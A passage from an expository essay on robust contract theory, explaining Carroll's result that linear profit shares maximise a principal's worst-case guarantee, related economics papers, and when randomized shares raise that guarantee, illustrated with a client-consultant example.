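The bonus of 10 guarantees the client nothing. It just covers the consultant's cost, and a consultant who gains nothing from the known action will drop it for a free action with almost any chance of success. The bonus would be the best scheme if the client were sure that the known action was the only one, since the client would then keep the whole surplus of 80. A share of one ninth also pays 10 for a complete solution and has the same flaw, so being linear isn't enough to make a scheme robust. The share must also leave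 the consultant with a gain from the known action, and in this example the best share is one third.

In the earlier example with three levels of effort, one overlooked shortcut left the designer with 0.8 under the optimal scheme for the known actions and 3 under a half share. Over all possible shortcuts, the optimal scheme guarantees 0.67 and the half share guarantees 1. The half share still guarantees more, but the difference is much smaller than it was with that one shortcut.

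### Why the best guarantee comes from a linear scheme

Carroll's main theorem is that some linear scheme has the highest guarantee of all schemes, whatever the known actions are. The designer knows little about what the agent will do, except that it will get at least its assured payoff. To derive a minimum for their own payoff from this, the designer needs a relation between the agent's pay and their own payoff that holds at every outcome. Carroll shows that every scheme's guarantee comes from a linear relation of this kind, even when the scheme isn't linear.

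For example, on a graph with the outcome on the horizontal axis and pay on the vertical axis, the bonus for 60 or more consists of the three points (0, 0), (60, 30) and (90, 30). An action gives each of these outcomes some probability, so its expected outcome and expected pay form a point in the triangle with those corners. The consultant rejects any action with expected pay below 20. The client's payoff is the outcome minus the pay, so the worst remaining point for the client is (40, 20), where the triangle's left edge reaches a height of 20, and the client gets 20 there.

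The left edge lies on the line w = y/2, and no part of the triangle is above that line. Carroll calls it a support line and treats it as a scheme, here a half share. Since the line is never below the original scheme, the consultant's assured payoff can't fall, and here it rises from 20 to 35. The client still gets at least as much as the consultant is paid, so the guarantee also rises from 20 to 35.

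Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, turn this picture into a short proof. Number the outcomes y₁, y₂ and so on, starting from y₁ = 0, and write wᵢ for the pay at outcome yᵢ and πᵢ for its probability under the unknown action. The guarantee is the solution to this problem:

minimise Σ πᵢ(yᵢ − wᵢ)
subject to Σ πᵢwᵢ − c ≥ U₀(w), Σ πᵢ = 1, πᵢ ≥ 0 and c ≥ 0

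Every linear minimisation problem has a companion maximisation problem, called its dual, and if the minimum is finite, the two have the same optimal value. Here the dual is:

maximise λU₀(w) + μ
subject to λwᵢ + μ ≤ yᵢ − wᵢ for every outcome, and λ ≥ 0

Under the dual's constraint, the designer keeps at least λ times the agent's pay, plus μ, at every outcome, so the same bound holds on average. Since the agent's average pay is at least U₀(w), the designer gets at least λU₀(w) + μ on average. Solving the dual gives the λ and μ that make this lower bound as high as possible. For the bonus, they are λ = 1 and μ = 0, which gives the bound of 20.

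The proof starts from any scheme w and builds a linear scheme that guarantees at least as much:

1. Let λ and μ be a solution to the dual. Then V(w) = λU₀(w) + μ.
2. At the lowest outcome, y₁ = 0, the constraint becomes μ ≤ −(1 + λ)w₁. Since w₁ can't be negative, μ can't be positive.
3. Rearranging the constraint for the other outcomes gives wᵢ ≤ (yᵢ − μ)/(1 + λ). Define a new scheme ŵ that pays exactly the right-hand side. It is affine, and it never pays less than w, so it respects limited liability.
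4. Under ŵ the constraint holds with equality, so λ and μ still give a valid lower bound, and V(ŵ) ≥ λU₀(ŵ) + μ. The new scheme pays at least as much as the old one for every outcome, so U₀(ŵ) ≥ U₀(w). Hence V(ŵ) ≥ V(w).
5. The constant in ŵ is −μ/(1 + λ), which is zero or positive. It doesn't influence the agent's choice, so the designer can remove it and keep the money. What remains is a linear scheme with share 1/(1 + λ).

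This shows that for every scheme, some linear scheme has a guarantee at least as high. Carroll notes that a linear scheme's guarantee varies continuously with the share, so some share between 0 and 1 gives the highest guarantee.

Carroll finds the line with the separating hyperplane theorem, a result from geometry, and Kambhampati and colleagues regard this proof as fundamentally the same as their own. When the agent is indifferent between actions, Carroll assumes it picks the one that is best for the designer, while Kambhampati and colleagues assume it picks the worst. The best possible guarantee is the same under both assumptions. The choice matters only when a valuable known action is free. Carroll's designer can then pay nothing, because the indifferent agent will still act in the designer's interest, whereas the other designer has to offer a tiny share.

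The theorem compares schemes that the designer chooses without randomizing. Kambhampati and colleagues mainly study a designer who draws the scheme at random. Doing so can raise the guarantee further, though each scheme in the draw can still be linear.

### A quick way to convert a scheme

Carroll gives a second, more direct proof, suggested by Lucas Maestri, that also yields a simple rule for replacing an existing scheme. The designer takes the action that the agent would choose if it had only the known actions, and divides the expected pay for that action by its expected outcome. A linear scheme that pays this share of the outcome guarantees at least as much as the original. The bonus for 60 or more pays 30 for an outcome of 90, so the rule replaces it with a one-third share, and the guarantee rises from 20 to 40.

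Suppose the agent prefers some unknown action under the new share. If that action's expected outcome is at least as high as the known action's, the designer is no worse off than with the known action under the original scheme. If it is lower, say half as high, there could be a second unknown action that costs the same as the first, has an even chance of the same results as the known action, and otherwise produces nothing. Under the original scheme, the second action would pay the agent at least as much as the first pays under the new share, so the agent would choose it. The designer would then get no more than under the new share. The original scheme therefore guarantees the designer no more than the linear scheme does.

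Carroll nevertheless puts the support line first because it extends more easily to cases where the designer measures several things at once and makes it easier to show when only linear schemes are optimal.

### When every optimal scheme is linear

The theorem allows ties. In the table, the bonus of 30 for a complete solution guarantees 40, as much as the one-third share does. The two schemes differ only in what they pay for a partial solution, and the known action never produces one. Paying 20 for a partial solution therefore doesn't change the consultant's guaranteed payoff.

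Carroll excludes such ties with a condition called full support, under which every known action, except doing nothing at no cost, gives every possible outcome positive probability. If the condition holds, every scheme with the highest guarantee is linear. This is because, in step 4 of the proof, if ŵ pays more than w for any outcome, the agent's assured payoff now rises strictly, and the guarantee rises with it.

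Suppose the known action produces 90 with probability 0.9, and 60 and 0 with probability 0.05 each, still at a cost of 10. The expected outcome is 84. The bonus for a complete solution now gives the consultant 27 − 10 = 17 and guarantees the client 34. The one-third share gives the consultant 28 − 10 = 18 and guarantees the client 36. The share also pays 20 for a partial solution, which adds 1 to the consultant's assured payoff and therefore 2 to the client's guarantee.

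Few real actions rule out any outcome completely, so the condition isn't very demanding. But the example also shows that a nonlinear scheme can come close to the best guarantee. A client who already uses such a bonus would gain only about 6 per cent by switching.

### What the proof depends on

The set of possible unknown actions has to be rich, in the sense that an unknown action could have any distribution of outcomes. The set of actions the agent actually has can be small, and Carroll's results stay the same if the designer thinks there is at most one unknown action. If the designer can rule out everything except small variations on the known actions, the worst case may lie inside the figure in Carroll's graph instead of on its edge. Then there is no support line, and the theorem doesn't apply. The guarantees in the table would also be far too pessimistic. For example, if every unknown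 action produced a complete solution at least 95 per cent of the time, the bonus of 10 would bring the client at least 76 on average, not 0.

Carroll concedes that the worst cases above are unrealistic, because the agent produces a lot of output at no cost to itself. A linear scheme is still optimal if the designer knows a minimum cost for each level of expected output.

Limited liability is also essential. Without it, the client could sell the consultant the whole project for 80, as described earlier, and would keep that sum no matter what the consultant did next. No scheme can guarantee more, because the known action may be the only one. The floor on pay therefore halves the client's guarantee in this example. If the floor were 5 instead of zero, the best scheme would pay the consultant 5 plus a share of the outcome.

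The cost of an action must also have a known lower limit. An action's private benefits to the agent count as a negative cost. A consultant might enjoy trying a fashionable method, or use the project to find other clients. If such benefits can be worth up to 5, the consultant may accept an action that pays only 15, and the one-third share guarantees 30 instead of 40. If they can be worth up to 30, the one-third share guarantees nothing, although a two-thirds share still guarantees 10. If they can reach 80, the whole surplus from the known action, no scheme guarantees anything. Carroll therefore considers the model unsuitable for cases where the agent might steal all the output.

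Finally, the guarantee requires the designer and the agent to agree on the odds of each action. Suppose the consultant believes that a free shortcut has a 70 per cent chance of giving a complete solution. Under the one-third share, the shortcut seems to be worth 21, which is better than 20, so the consultant takes it. If the real chance is 10 per cent, the client gets 6 on average, far below the guarantee of 40. Carroll defends treating odds and actions differently by arguing that the risks of a given action may depend on fairly familiar events, whereas the set of all possible actions is too abstract for the designer to assign probabilities to. That may be reasonable for a farmer whose risk is the weather, but it's less convincing for an action that nobody has tried before.

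The assumption of risk-neutrality matters less. Carroll notes that if both parties' attitudes to risk are known, a similar argument works with utility in place of money.

### Earlier arguments for linear schemes

Carroll is surprised that the result didn't appear much earlier, given how simple the mathematics is. Several economists had come close, but each relied on a more specific model of the agent.

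Hurwicz and Shapiro (1977), in *Incentive Structures Maximizing Residual Gain under Incomplete Information*, consider a landlord and a sharecropper. The worker chooses the output y, which doesn't depend on luck, at a cost of ay². The landlord knows the form of this cost but not the number a. If the worker keeps a share k, the best output for the worker is k/(2a), and the landlord gets k(1 − k)/(2a). This is largest when k is one half, whatever a is. For example, if a is 1/200, the worker produces 50 and the landlord gets 25.

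A landlord who knew a could use a nonlinear scheme to take almost the whole available surplus, which is 1/(4a), or 50 in the example. The half share earns half as much, whatever the value of a. Hurwicz and Shapiro prove that no other scheme in a very broad class, including schemes with kinks and jumps, can guarantee such a high proportion. They had to compare proportions because, if a is large enough, the worker produces almost nothing and the landlord gets almost nothing under any scheme. Carroll avoids this problem by assuming that the designer knows of at least one worthwhile action.

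Real sharecroppers often get half the crop, as in this result, but the even split depends on what the landlord knows about costs. The proof also covers costs that aren't quadratic, as long as marginal cost starts at zero and rises at a rate that never slows. But if the landlord knows that the cost is proportional to y³, the best share is one third. If the landlord knows a positive lower or upper limit on a, some nonlinear scheme is at least as good as the half share for every possible worker and better for some.

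Diamond's reasoning is closer to Carroll's. In *Managerial Incentives* (Diamond 1995), a manager first decides whether to make an effort, and can then use fair gambles and insurance to rearrange the probabilities of the outcomes in any way that keeps the average the same. Suppose the possible outcomes are again 0, 60 and 90, and an effort that costs 10 raises the average from 45 to 75. A one-third share is just enough to motivate the manager, because effort then raises expected pay by 10, from 15 to 25.

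A bonus for reaching 60 would cost much more. A hard-working manager could guarantee it by mixing outcomes of 60 and 90, but a lazy manager could turn the average of 45 into a three-quarters chance of 60. Effort would raise the chance of the bonus only from 75 to 100 per cent, so the bonus would have to be 40 to make up for the cost of effort. Diamond proves that when all these gambles are available, no scheme that motivates effort is cheaper than a linear one.

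However, many schemes are equally cheap. In the example, a bonus of 30 for an outcome of 90 also costs 25 on average. Diamond assumes the designer knows exactly which gambles the manager can take. In Carroll's model, the designer knows only that such actions may exist, and this uncertainty can make the linear scheme the only optimal one. Carroll also considers it restrictive to assume that there are exactly two levels of effort and that all distributions with the same average have the same cost.

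Diamond has another argument, which applies to large firms even if the manager can't take every fair gamble. Motivating a manager may cost millions, while the manager's decisions affect profits in the billions. Good decisions then matter more than saving on pay, and as the cost of effort shrinks relative to profits, the optimal scheme approaches a linear one. This argument requires that the manager can vary the probabilities of the different outcomes independently. If a single decision shifts them all together, many schemes lead to the same decision, and the designer can choose the one that motivates effort most cheaply, which may be far from linear.

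The same lower bound as Carroll's appears in Chassang (2011), in *Calibrated Incentive Contracts*, which concerns a client who hires an investment manager without knowing how good the manager's information is or what it costs to obtain. Chassang's benchmark scheme pays the manager a share α of the difference between the actual result and what the client could have earned from public information alone. If research that costs c can bring in an additional return of r, the client gets at least

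(1 − α)(r − c/α)

With r = 90, c = 10 and a share of one third, this is 40, as in the consulting example.

Chassang's client knows of no action sure to be available, so, as in the sharecropping model, the client's lowest payoff is close to zero under any scheme. Chassang therefore compares schemes by the client's gain as a fraction of the largest surplus that the client and agent could have created together. Suppose the client knows only that, at the most efficient level of research, costs are at most a fraction ρ of returns. The best scheme is then linear with a share of √ρ, and it guarantees the client at least (1 − √ρ)/(1 + √ρ) of that surplus. If ρ is 1/9, the share is one third and the client is sure of half the surplus. This matches the consulting example, where the cost was a ninth of the outcome and the client was sure of 40 out of 80.

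Carroll considers the choice between a proportion and a plain expected payoff partly a matter of taste. A more important difference is that Chassang's benchmark scheme makes the manager pay for losses, which violates limited liability. Chassang therefore designs schemes that come close to the benchmark over many periods without ever charging the manager. When the manager's past pay exceeds what the results justify, the client stops paying the manager for a while and may invest less money on the manager's advice.

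Chassang also proves that, under the benchmark, the manager's total expected pay is at least zero exactly when the client's expected gain is at least zero. This holds whatever the manager does, even by mistake. Only linear schemes have this property in every environment.

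## Choose the share, and count what the guarantee costs

A designer who accepts Carroll's argument for linear schemes only has to choose the share. Calculating it requires just the expected outcome and cost of each known action, but the resulting share can be much larger than the designer would otherwise have offered.

### The best share for one known action

Write E[y] for the known action's expected outcome and c for its cost. Under a share α, the agent's assured payoff is αE[y] − c, so the formula for a linear scheme's guarantee becomes

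V(α) = [(1 − α)/α] × (αE[y] − c) = E[y] + c − αE[y] − c/α

Raising the share changes the last two terms. The designer hands over more of the outcome, so αE[y] rises. But the agent also gains more from the known action and would need a better alternative to abandon it, so c/α falls. The two effects balance when E[y] = c/α², which gives Carroll's formulas for the best share and its guarantee:

α = √(c/E[y]) and V = (√E[y] − √c)²

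In the consulting example, the best share is √(10/90), or one third, and the guarantee is 90 + 10 − 2√900 = 40.

The share depends only on the ratio of cost to expected outcome, so a project ten times as large and ten times as costly calls for the same share. The ratio also determines how much of the surplus, E[y] − c, the designer can guarantee. If the cost is a hundredth of the expected outcome, a share of 10 per cent guarantees the designer 82 per cent of the surplus. If the cost is a quarter of the expected outcome, the share rises to one half and the guarantee falls to a third of the surplus.

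### More than one known action

Suppose the client learns that the consultant could also redesign the whole ordering process, with an expected outcome of 160 and a cost of 30. Under Carroll's rule, the client calculates √E[y] − √c for each known action, picks the action with the highest result, and sets the share for that action. Interviewing customers gives 9.49 − 3.16 = 6.32, and the redesign gives 12.65 − 5.48 = 7.17. The best share is now √(30/160), about 0.43, and the guarantee is 7.17², or about 51.

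If the client had left the share at one third, the guarantee would still have risen from 40 to about 47, because at that share the redesign is worth 23 to the consultant and the interviews are worth only 20. So more than half of the improvement comes from learning about the redesign, and the rest comes from adjusting the share.

The rule can favour an action with a smaller surplus. A project worth 200 that costs 100 creates a surplus of 100, compared with 80 from the interviews, but it scores only 4.14 and could guarantee the client no more than 17. A client who knew of only these two actions should keep the share at one third and ignore the larger project.

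### The price of the guarantee

If the client is certain that the consultant's only options are to do the interviews or do nothing, the best share is one ninth, which just covers the consultant's cost. The table compares this share with more generous ones.

| Share | Client's payoff if the interviews are the only alternative to idleness | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 80 | 0 |
| 1/5 | 72 | 32 |
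| 1/4 | 67.5 | 37.5 |
| 1/3 | 60 | 40 |
| 1/2 | 45 | 35 |

Raising the share from one ninth to one third increases the client's guarantee from 0 to 40, but the client gives up 20 if the interviews turn out to be the only option. Most of the increase in the guarantee comes from the first part of the raise: going from one ninth to one fifth adds 32 and gives up 8, whereas going from one quarter to one third adds only 2.5 and gives up 7.5. A client who thinks the interviews may well be the only option therefore has good reason to offer slightly less than the one third given by the formula.

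Many models assume that the designer knows the whole environment and then consider only linear schemes, because the algebra is easier. Carroll warns other economists that the theorem can't justify this restriction, because it applies to a designer who doesn't know the whole environment. In this example, the theorem supports a share of one third, while the best linear share in those models would be one ninth.

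### When the designer misjudges the cost

The formula for V(α) holds for any share, including one the designer chose by mistake. Suppose the client offers one third, believing that the interviews cost the consultant 10, when the true cost is c. The guarantee is then 2 × (30 − c). If c is 15, the client is sure of 30 instead of 40. A client who knew the true cost would have offered 0.41 and been sure of 31.5, so the wrong share accounts for only 1.5 of the drop, and the higher cost of the work accounts for the rest. A larger mistake matters more. If c is 30, the one-third share guarantees nothing, while the right share would still guarantee 16.

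The share of one ninth is much more fragile. If the interviews cost 11 instead of 10, the consultant does nothing and the client's payoff falls from 80 to 0, even if there are no unknown actions.

A client who knows only that the cost is at most 15 can use 15 in the formula. The resulting share guarantees 31.5 for any cost up to 15, and 38.8 if the cost is 10. Carroll shows that the theorem still holds under this kind of uncertainty about the known actions, so no nonlinear scheme could guarantee more.

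### How much a linear scheme can lose when the designer knows everything

A designer who knows every action may do better with a nonlinear scheme than with the best linear share. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) works out how much better.

In their smallest example, the agent can produce an outcome of 1 for free or an outcome of 3 at a cost of 4/3. The best scheme pays 4/3 for the higher outcome and nothing for the lower one, which leaves the designer with 5/3. A linear scheme also has to pay the agent for the unit it would have produced anyway. The share has to be two thirds to make the extra effort worthwhile, so the designer keeps 1, the same as if it paid nothing and accepted the lower outcome.

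The gap can grow with the number of actions. This table follows a recipe from Dütting and colleagues' introduction for computer scientists.

| Outcome | Cost | Surplus | Smallest share that makes the agent choose it | Left for the designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 0.99 | 1 |

No linear scheme earns the designer more than 1. If each action produces its outcome for certain, the designer can keep 2.8 by paying 97.2 for an outcome of 100 and nothing for any other outcome. With steeper steps, the ratio between these two earnings can get arbitrarily close to 3, and with n actions it can get arbitrarily close to n.

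With n possible actions, the best linear scheme earns the designer at least 1/n of the largest surplus. As the agent's share rises from 0 to 1, the agent switches to actions with higher outcomes and surpluses. At each switch the agent is indifferent between the old action and the new one, so the whole increase in surplus goes to the designer, whose payoff at that share is at least as large as the increase. At a share of 1, the agent chooses the action with the largest surplus, so the increases and the surplus from the starting action add up to that surplus. There are at most n of these amounts, so at least one is 1/n of the total or more, and the designer can earn at least that amount by choosing the corresponding share.

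Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen also prove bounds that don't depend on the number of actions. If the highest expected outcome is H times the lowest, the worst possible ratio between the earnings of the optimal scheme and those of the best linear one grows only with the logarithm of H. For example, if all expected outcomes lie between 1 and 8, the optimal scheme earns at most six times as much as the best linear one. A similar bound holds for the spread of costs. Having few possible outcomes doesn't limit the ratio, which can be arbitrarily large with only three.

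A linear scheme can therefore be drastically worse only if there are many actions and both outcomes and costs vary enormously. Dütting and colleagues note that few popular models have all these features. Linearity isn't always the cause of a large loss either, since with n actions, even the best scheme in which pay never falls as the outcome rises can earn as little as 1/(n − 1) of the optimum. The extreme examples also depend on projects like the last one in the table, which uses up 97 per cent of what it produces. But a factor of six is still a large loss, and a designer who knows the environment has no reason to accept it.

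### Should the worst case decide?

Economists who prefer to work with probabilities object that the worst case may be very unlikely. Brooks and Du, who use worst-case reasoning themselves, illustrate this objection with two schemes in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2025). The first always earns the designer 1. The second earns 2 in every environment except one, where it earns nothing. The first has the better guarantee, but most people would choose the second if the exception seemed far-fetched.

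Suppose the client in the consulting example is sure that the consultant has exactly one free shortcut, and thinks its expected outcome is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 90. The best linear scheme on average is then a share of two ninths, which gives the client an expected payoff of 61. A share of one third gives 57, so this client loses very little by reasoning from the worst case. If the client instead thinks there is only a one in ten chance that such a shortcut exists, the best share is again one ninth, with an expected payoff of 76, and a share of one third gives only 60.

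Carroll (2018) replies in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* that real designers seldom maximise a worst case, but they also seldom have a complete set of probabilities. He thinks the truth lies somewhere in between, which is hard to model, and that both extremes can be instructive. He also suggests using the criterion to study what certain schemes can achieve with little information, rather than to describe how anyone makes decisions. This is a good defence of the theory, but it doesn't help a client choose between one ninth and one third. Carroll is right, though, that probabilities are hard to get. The figure of two ninths rests entirely on a distribution made up for the arithmetic, and a client facing shortcuts that nobody has thought of would have no better basis for choosing a distribution.

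Brooks and Du give more practical advice. They suggest that the designer check whether the worst case is plausible and, if it isn't, exclude it and recalculate. For the one-ninth share, the worst case is a consultant who makes no real effort and has a tiny chance of success anyway, which few clients would rule out. For the one-third share, it is a free action worth 60 on average, which is much harder to imagine. This check counts heavily against one ninth, but it suggests that one third may be more protection than the client needs.

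The criterion also can't choose between schemes with the same guarantee, such as the one-third share and the bonus of 30 for a complete solution. Carroll cites Tilman Börgers's objection that a scheme with the best possible guarantee may still be worse than another scheme in some environments and better in none.

*Robust Contract Design*, Pavan's lecture slides about procurement, describes a compromise that deals with ties and makes some use of probabilities. A designer trusts a model of the environment but needs approval from a supervisor who doesn't. The supervisor accepts any scheme whose guarantee is at least a certain fraction of the best possible guarantee, and the designer uses the model to choose among these schemes. If the fraction is nine tenths, our client needs a guarantee of 36 and can lower the share to 0.23. A client whose model contains only the interviews and idleness would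 then expect to keep 69 instead of 60. The supervisor can also represent the designer's own doubts about the model.

### Ratios and regret

Some theorists keep the worst case but compare the designer's payoff with what was achievable in each environment, so that an environment in which nobody could have earned much no longer determines the answer. This doesn't meet the objection about likelihood, since a very improbable environment still can.

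One such measure is the ratio between the designer's payoff and the largest possible surplus, which Hurwicz and Shapiro used for sharecropping. *Procurement without Priors* (Bergemann, Heumann and Morris, 2025) applies it to a buyer who knows what each quantity of a good is worth but not what it costs the supplier. Suppose a quantity q is worth 2√q to the buyer, who offers the supplier half of that value. If each unit costs 0.1, the supplier delivers 25 units and the buyer keeps 5, while the largest possible surplus, from 100 units, is 10. If each unit costs 1, the supplier delivers a quarter of a unit and the buyer keeps 0.5 out of a possible 1. The buyer gets half of the largest possible surplus whatever the cost per unit, and no other payment rule guarantees a larger fraction. If the cost per unit may also rise with quantity, the best share to offer the supplier is about 0.41, which guarantees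 the buyer about 41 per cent of the largest possible surplus.

Bergemann and colleagues recommend the ratio for public agencies, which need one rule for both small and large purchases. It is less suitable for a buyer who makes one large purchase and many small ones, because by that measure losing half of the surplus from the large purchase counts no more than losing half of the surplus from a small one.

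A pure share isn't always best under a ratio criterion. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies engineers who test new product features in noisy experiments. The firm launches a feature if it tests well enough, and can pay the engineer a bonus for the launch, a share of the feature's long-run value, or both. A launched feature may be harmful, but the engineer's loss is capped. A pure share can therefore reward the engineer for testing features that are bad for the firm, and in some cases only a combination of share and bonus guarantees the firm a positive fraction of the possible profit. This problem doesn't arise in Carroll's model, where the outcome is never below zero, so a share of it never falls below the floor on pay.

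Regret is the difference, rather than the ratio, between what the designer could have earned with full knowledge and what they do earn. In *Regret-Minimizing Contracts*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2024) look for schemes that keep the largest possible regret small when the designer knows the agent's actions but is unsure of their costs. They start with a scheme that suits one estimate of the costs, then add to the agent's reward a small share of what the designer would have kept.

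In the earlier example with three levels of effort, the optimal scheme paid 3 for an outcome of 7. It left the designer with 3.5 and the agent indifferent between moderate and high effort. If high effort costs 2.1 instead of 2, the agent switches to moderate effort and the designer gets only 2.5. Giving the agent an additional tenth of the designer's remainder raises the payments to 3.4 for an outcome of 7 and 0.1 for an outcome of 1. The agent then chooses high effort at either cost, and the designer keeps 3.15. Raising the bonus to 3.3 would be slightly cheaper in this case, but adding a share works for any scheme and any list of actions.

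Adding a share s of the remainder to the agent's payment lowers the designer's payoff by about s, on a scale from 0 to 1. But an error of δ in the costs then cannot lead the agent to choose an action that is worse for the designer by much more than δ/s. The sum of these two losses is smallest when s is about √δ, so the regret is also of that order. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that no scheme can do better in general, even if the designer draws payments at random or offers the agent a menu. A purely linear scheme can do much worse, because it may fall far short of the optimum even when the designer has all the costs right.

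## Decide whether to draw the share at random

So far the client has picked one share and offered it to the consultant. The client could instead toss a coin and offer one third for heads and one fifth for tails. The coin toss guarantees 44, which is more than the 40 guaranteed by one third alone, the 32 guaranteed by one fifth alone, or their average of 36.

The coin toss does better because no single unknown action is the worst for the client under both shares. Under one third, the worst is a free action with an expected outcome of 60. Under one fifth, the interviews bring the consultant 8, so a free action worth 40 can replace them. But a consultant who has both free actions will take the one worth 60 under either share, since it pays more. The client then gets 40 or 48, an average of 44. A consultant who has only the action worth 40 will use it under one fifth but do the interviews under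 one third, so the client gets 32 or 60, an average of 46. No other set of actions brings the average below 44.

If the best single scheme pays a positive share, then for any set of actions the agent might have, some other scheme would earn the designer more than the best one guarantees. Carroll inferred from this that a designer should be able to gain by randomizing, but left the question open. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, proved this using a mixture like the coin toss, with an even chance of the best single share and a slightly lower one. In the worst case the agent produces the same under both, and the designer sometimes pays less for it. The proof also works for agents who dislike risk, although the schemes are then no longer linear in the outcome.

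### Why the schemes in the draw can be linear

Kambhampati's result did not establish which random draw is best, and the best one might have included complicated schemes. Two groups, Kambhampati, Toikka and Vohra, and Peng and Tang, worked out the answer independently and then merged their papers. Kambhampati and colleagues prove that a designer who draws from any finite list of schemes can replace each scheme with a linear one, keep the same probabilities, and get a guarantee at least as good.

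The proof extends their argument for a single scheme:

1. For each scheme on the list, find the action that the agent takes under it in the worst case. The agent has all these actions whichever scheme comes up, so under each scheme it must prefer the intended action to the others, as well as to the known actions.
2. Draw an arrow from scheme s to scheme t if the worst case is limited by the agent's temptation, under s, to take the action intended for t.
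3. These arrows need not form a loop. Suppose that under each of two equally likely schemes, the agent would rather have the action intended for the other. Swapping the two actions would make the agent better off and leave the total surplus unchanged, so the designer would be worse off. The original actions were therefore not the worst case. A longer version of this argument deals with ties and larger loops.
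4. Without loops, at least one scheme has no arrows pointing to it. The designer can replace it with its support line, as in the proof for a single scheme, and drop the constant.
5. The same replacement then works for any scheme whose incoming arrows all come from linear schemes. Repeating it makes the whole list linear.

The list of schemes never gets longer, so linear schemes are also best for a designer who is willing to draw from only two or three schemes.

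### The best draw

Kambhampati and colleagues then find the best probabilities. As before, let U₀(α) be the agent's assured payoff under a share α. The highest guarantee from any draw is

V = max over α of U₀(α)/(−ln(1 − α))

The designer draws a share at random between 0 and α\*, where α\* is the share that achieves this maximum. The probability that the drawn share is at most α is ln(1 − α)/ln(1 − α\*). The density is proportional to 1/(1 − α), so higher shares are somewhat more likely than lower ones.

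In the consulting example, U₀(α) = 90α − 10 for any share above one ninth. The maximum is at α\* = 0.433, and the guarantee is 28.9/0.567, or about 51. The average share is only 0.24, but the consultant gets more than one third in about 28 per cent of draws.

This guarantee follows from adding up the consultant's gains as the share rises. Let e(α) be the expected outcome of the action that the consultant takes under a share α. Raising the share by a hundredth raises the consultant's payoff by about a hundredth of e(α). From a share of 0 to a share of 0.433, these increases must total at least 28.9, because the consultant could earn that much at the top share from the interviews alone. The client keeps (1 − α)e(α) at each share, and the density is 1/(0.567(1 − α)), so the factor 1 − α cancels. The client's average payoff is therefore the same total divided by 0.567, which is at least 51.

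Kambhampati and colleagues prove that no draw can guarantee more by constructing a set of actions for which every scheme earns the designer at most 51. In the example, this set is a continuous range of actions, from a free one worth 51 up to the interviews.

| Share offered | Expected outcome of the consultant's choice | Cost to the consultant | Left for the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 56.7 | 0.3 | 51 |
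| 0.2 | 63.8 | 1.4 | 51 |
| 0.3 | 72.9 | 3.7 | 51 |
| 0.4 | 85.1 | 8.0 | 51 |
| 0.433 | 90 | 10 | 51 |

A higher share makes the consultant choose a better action, but the client pays out the whole gain. Above a share of 0.433, the consultant can't do better than the interviews, so raising the share further only loses the client money. The set also contains every other distribution with the same expected outcomes and costs, so the client can't earn more with a nonlinear scheme.

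### What the draw depends on

The agent has to know the share before acting, but doesn't need to know that it was drawn at random. If the client tossed the coin only after the work was done, a risk-neutral consultant would treat the offer as a fixed share of 4/15, the average of one third and one fifth, and the guarantee would be 38.5.

The set of actions must also not depend on the draw. If it can, each share may face the set of actions that is worst for it, and the draw guarantees only the average of the shares' separate guarantees. The table shows how much this matters. Its third row gives the best draw from shares in steps of 10 per cent, calculated with Kambhampati and colleagues' formula for such a grid.

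| Scheme | Guarantee if the draw can't affect the set | Guarantee if it can | Client's payoff if the interviews are the only alternative to idleness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third for certain | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Even chance of 1/5 and 1/3 | 44 | 36 | 66 |
| 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, with chances of 20, 23, 26 and 31 per cent | 48 | 30 | 49 |
| Best draw between 0 and 0.433 | 51 | 27 | 51 |

Kambhampati concludes that whether a designer can ignore random schemes depends on the designer's beliefs about timing. A designer who expects the worst set of actions to follow every draw should keep the share at one third. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that if the uncertainty is about something physical, such as which agent the designer gets or which methods are feasible, a lottery held just before the offer shouldn't affect the agent or the methods.

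That argument is convincing for a consultant whom the client has already hired. It holds even if the consultant starts looking for shortcuts only after hearing a generous offer, because "look for a shortcut and use it" was among the possible actions all along. But if the client draws the share first and advertises it, a share of one fifth might attract different applicants, with different possible actions, than a share of one third. A client who has yet to hire should therefore do so before drawing the share.

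The last column of the table shows a drawback of the theoretically best draw. About a fifth of its shares are below one ninth, and a consultant whose only alternative to the interviews is idleness then does nothing. The coin toss avoids this problem. It guarantees more than a fixed third and earns more if the interviews are the only real option, so a client who is confident about the timing but doubts that the worst case is likely should prefer it to the full draw.

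### How large the gain can be

Kambhampati and colleagues prove that, with one known action, the ratio between the two guarantees grows without limit as the action's cost approaches its expected outcome. For an expected outcome of 90, the guarantees are as follows.

| Cost | Surplus | Best guarantee from a fixed share | Best guarantee from a draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 89.1 | 72.9 | 77.6 |
| 10 | 80 | 40 | 51 |
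| 45 | 45 | 7.7 | 16.8 |
| 81 | 9 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

The most impressive ratios are between small numbers. In the last row, the draw multiplies the guarantee by almost eight, but the client gains only 1.6. For a single known action, the gain is at most about 13 per cent of the expected outcome.

A draw can raise the client's guarantee without paying the agent less. Suppose the client knows that the consultant can also write a standard report worth 45 at no cost. The best fixed scheme is then to pay next to nothing and collect 45. The draw still guarantees 51, because it often gives the consultant a reason to do something better than the report. The consultant gains too, since almost every draw pays more than nothing.

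If the free report is worth 55, randomizing doesn't help, because the client can get 55 by paying almost nothing and no draw guarantees more. Kambhampati and colleagues show that, in their model, randomizing fails to help only when a known free action is so good that incentives aren't worth paying for. Without limited liability, randomizing couldn't help either, since selling the project to the consultant already guarantees the client the whole known surplus.

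Randomizing can also fail to help when the designer is uncertain about something other than the agent's actions. *Simple Incentives and Diverse Beliefs* (Rosenthal 2025) considers a designer who knows the agent's possible efforts and their costs but not what the agent believes about the outcomes. In one example, low, medium and high effort cost 0, 5 and 20 and have expected outcomes of 40, 80 and 120. A single outcome can be as high as 250. A share of three eighths leads the agent to choose high effort and guarantees the designer 75.

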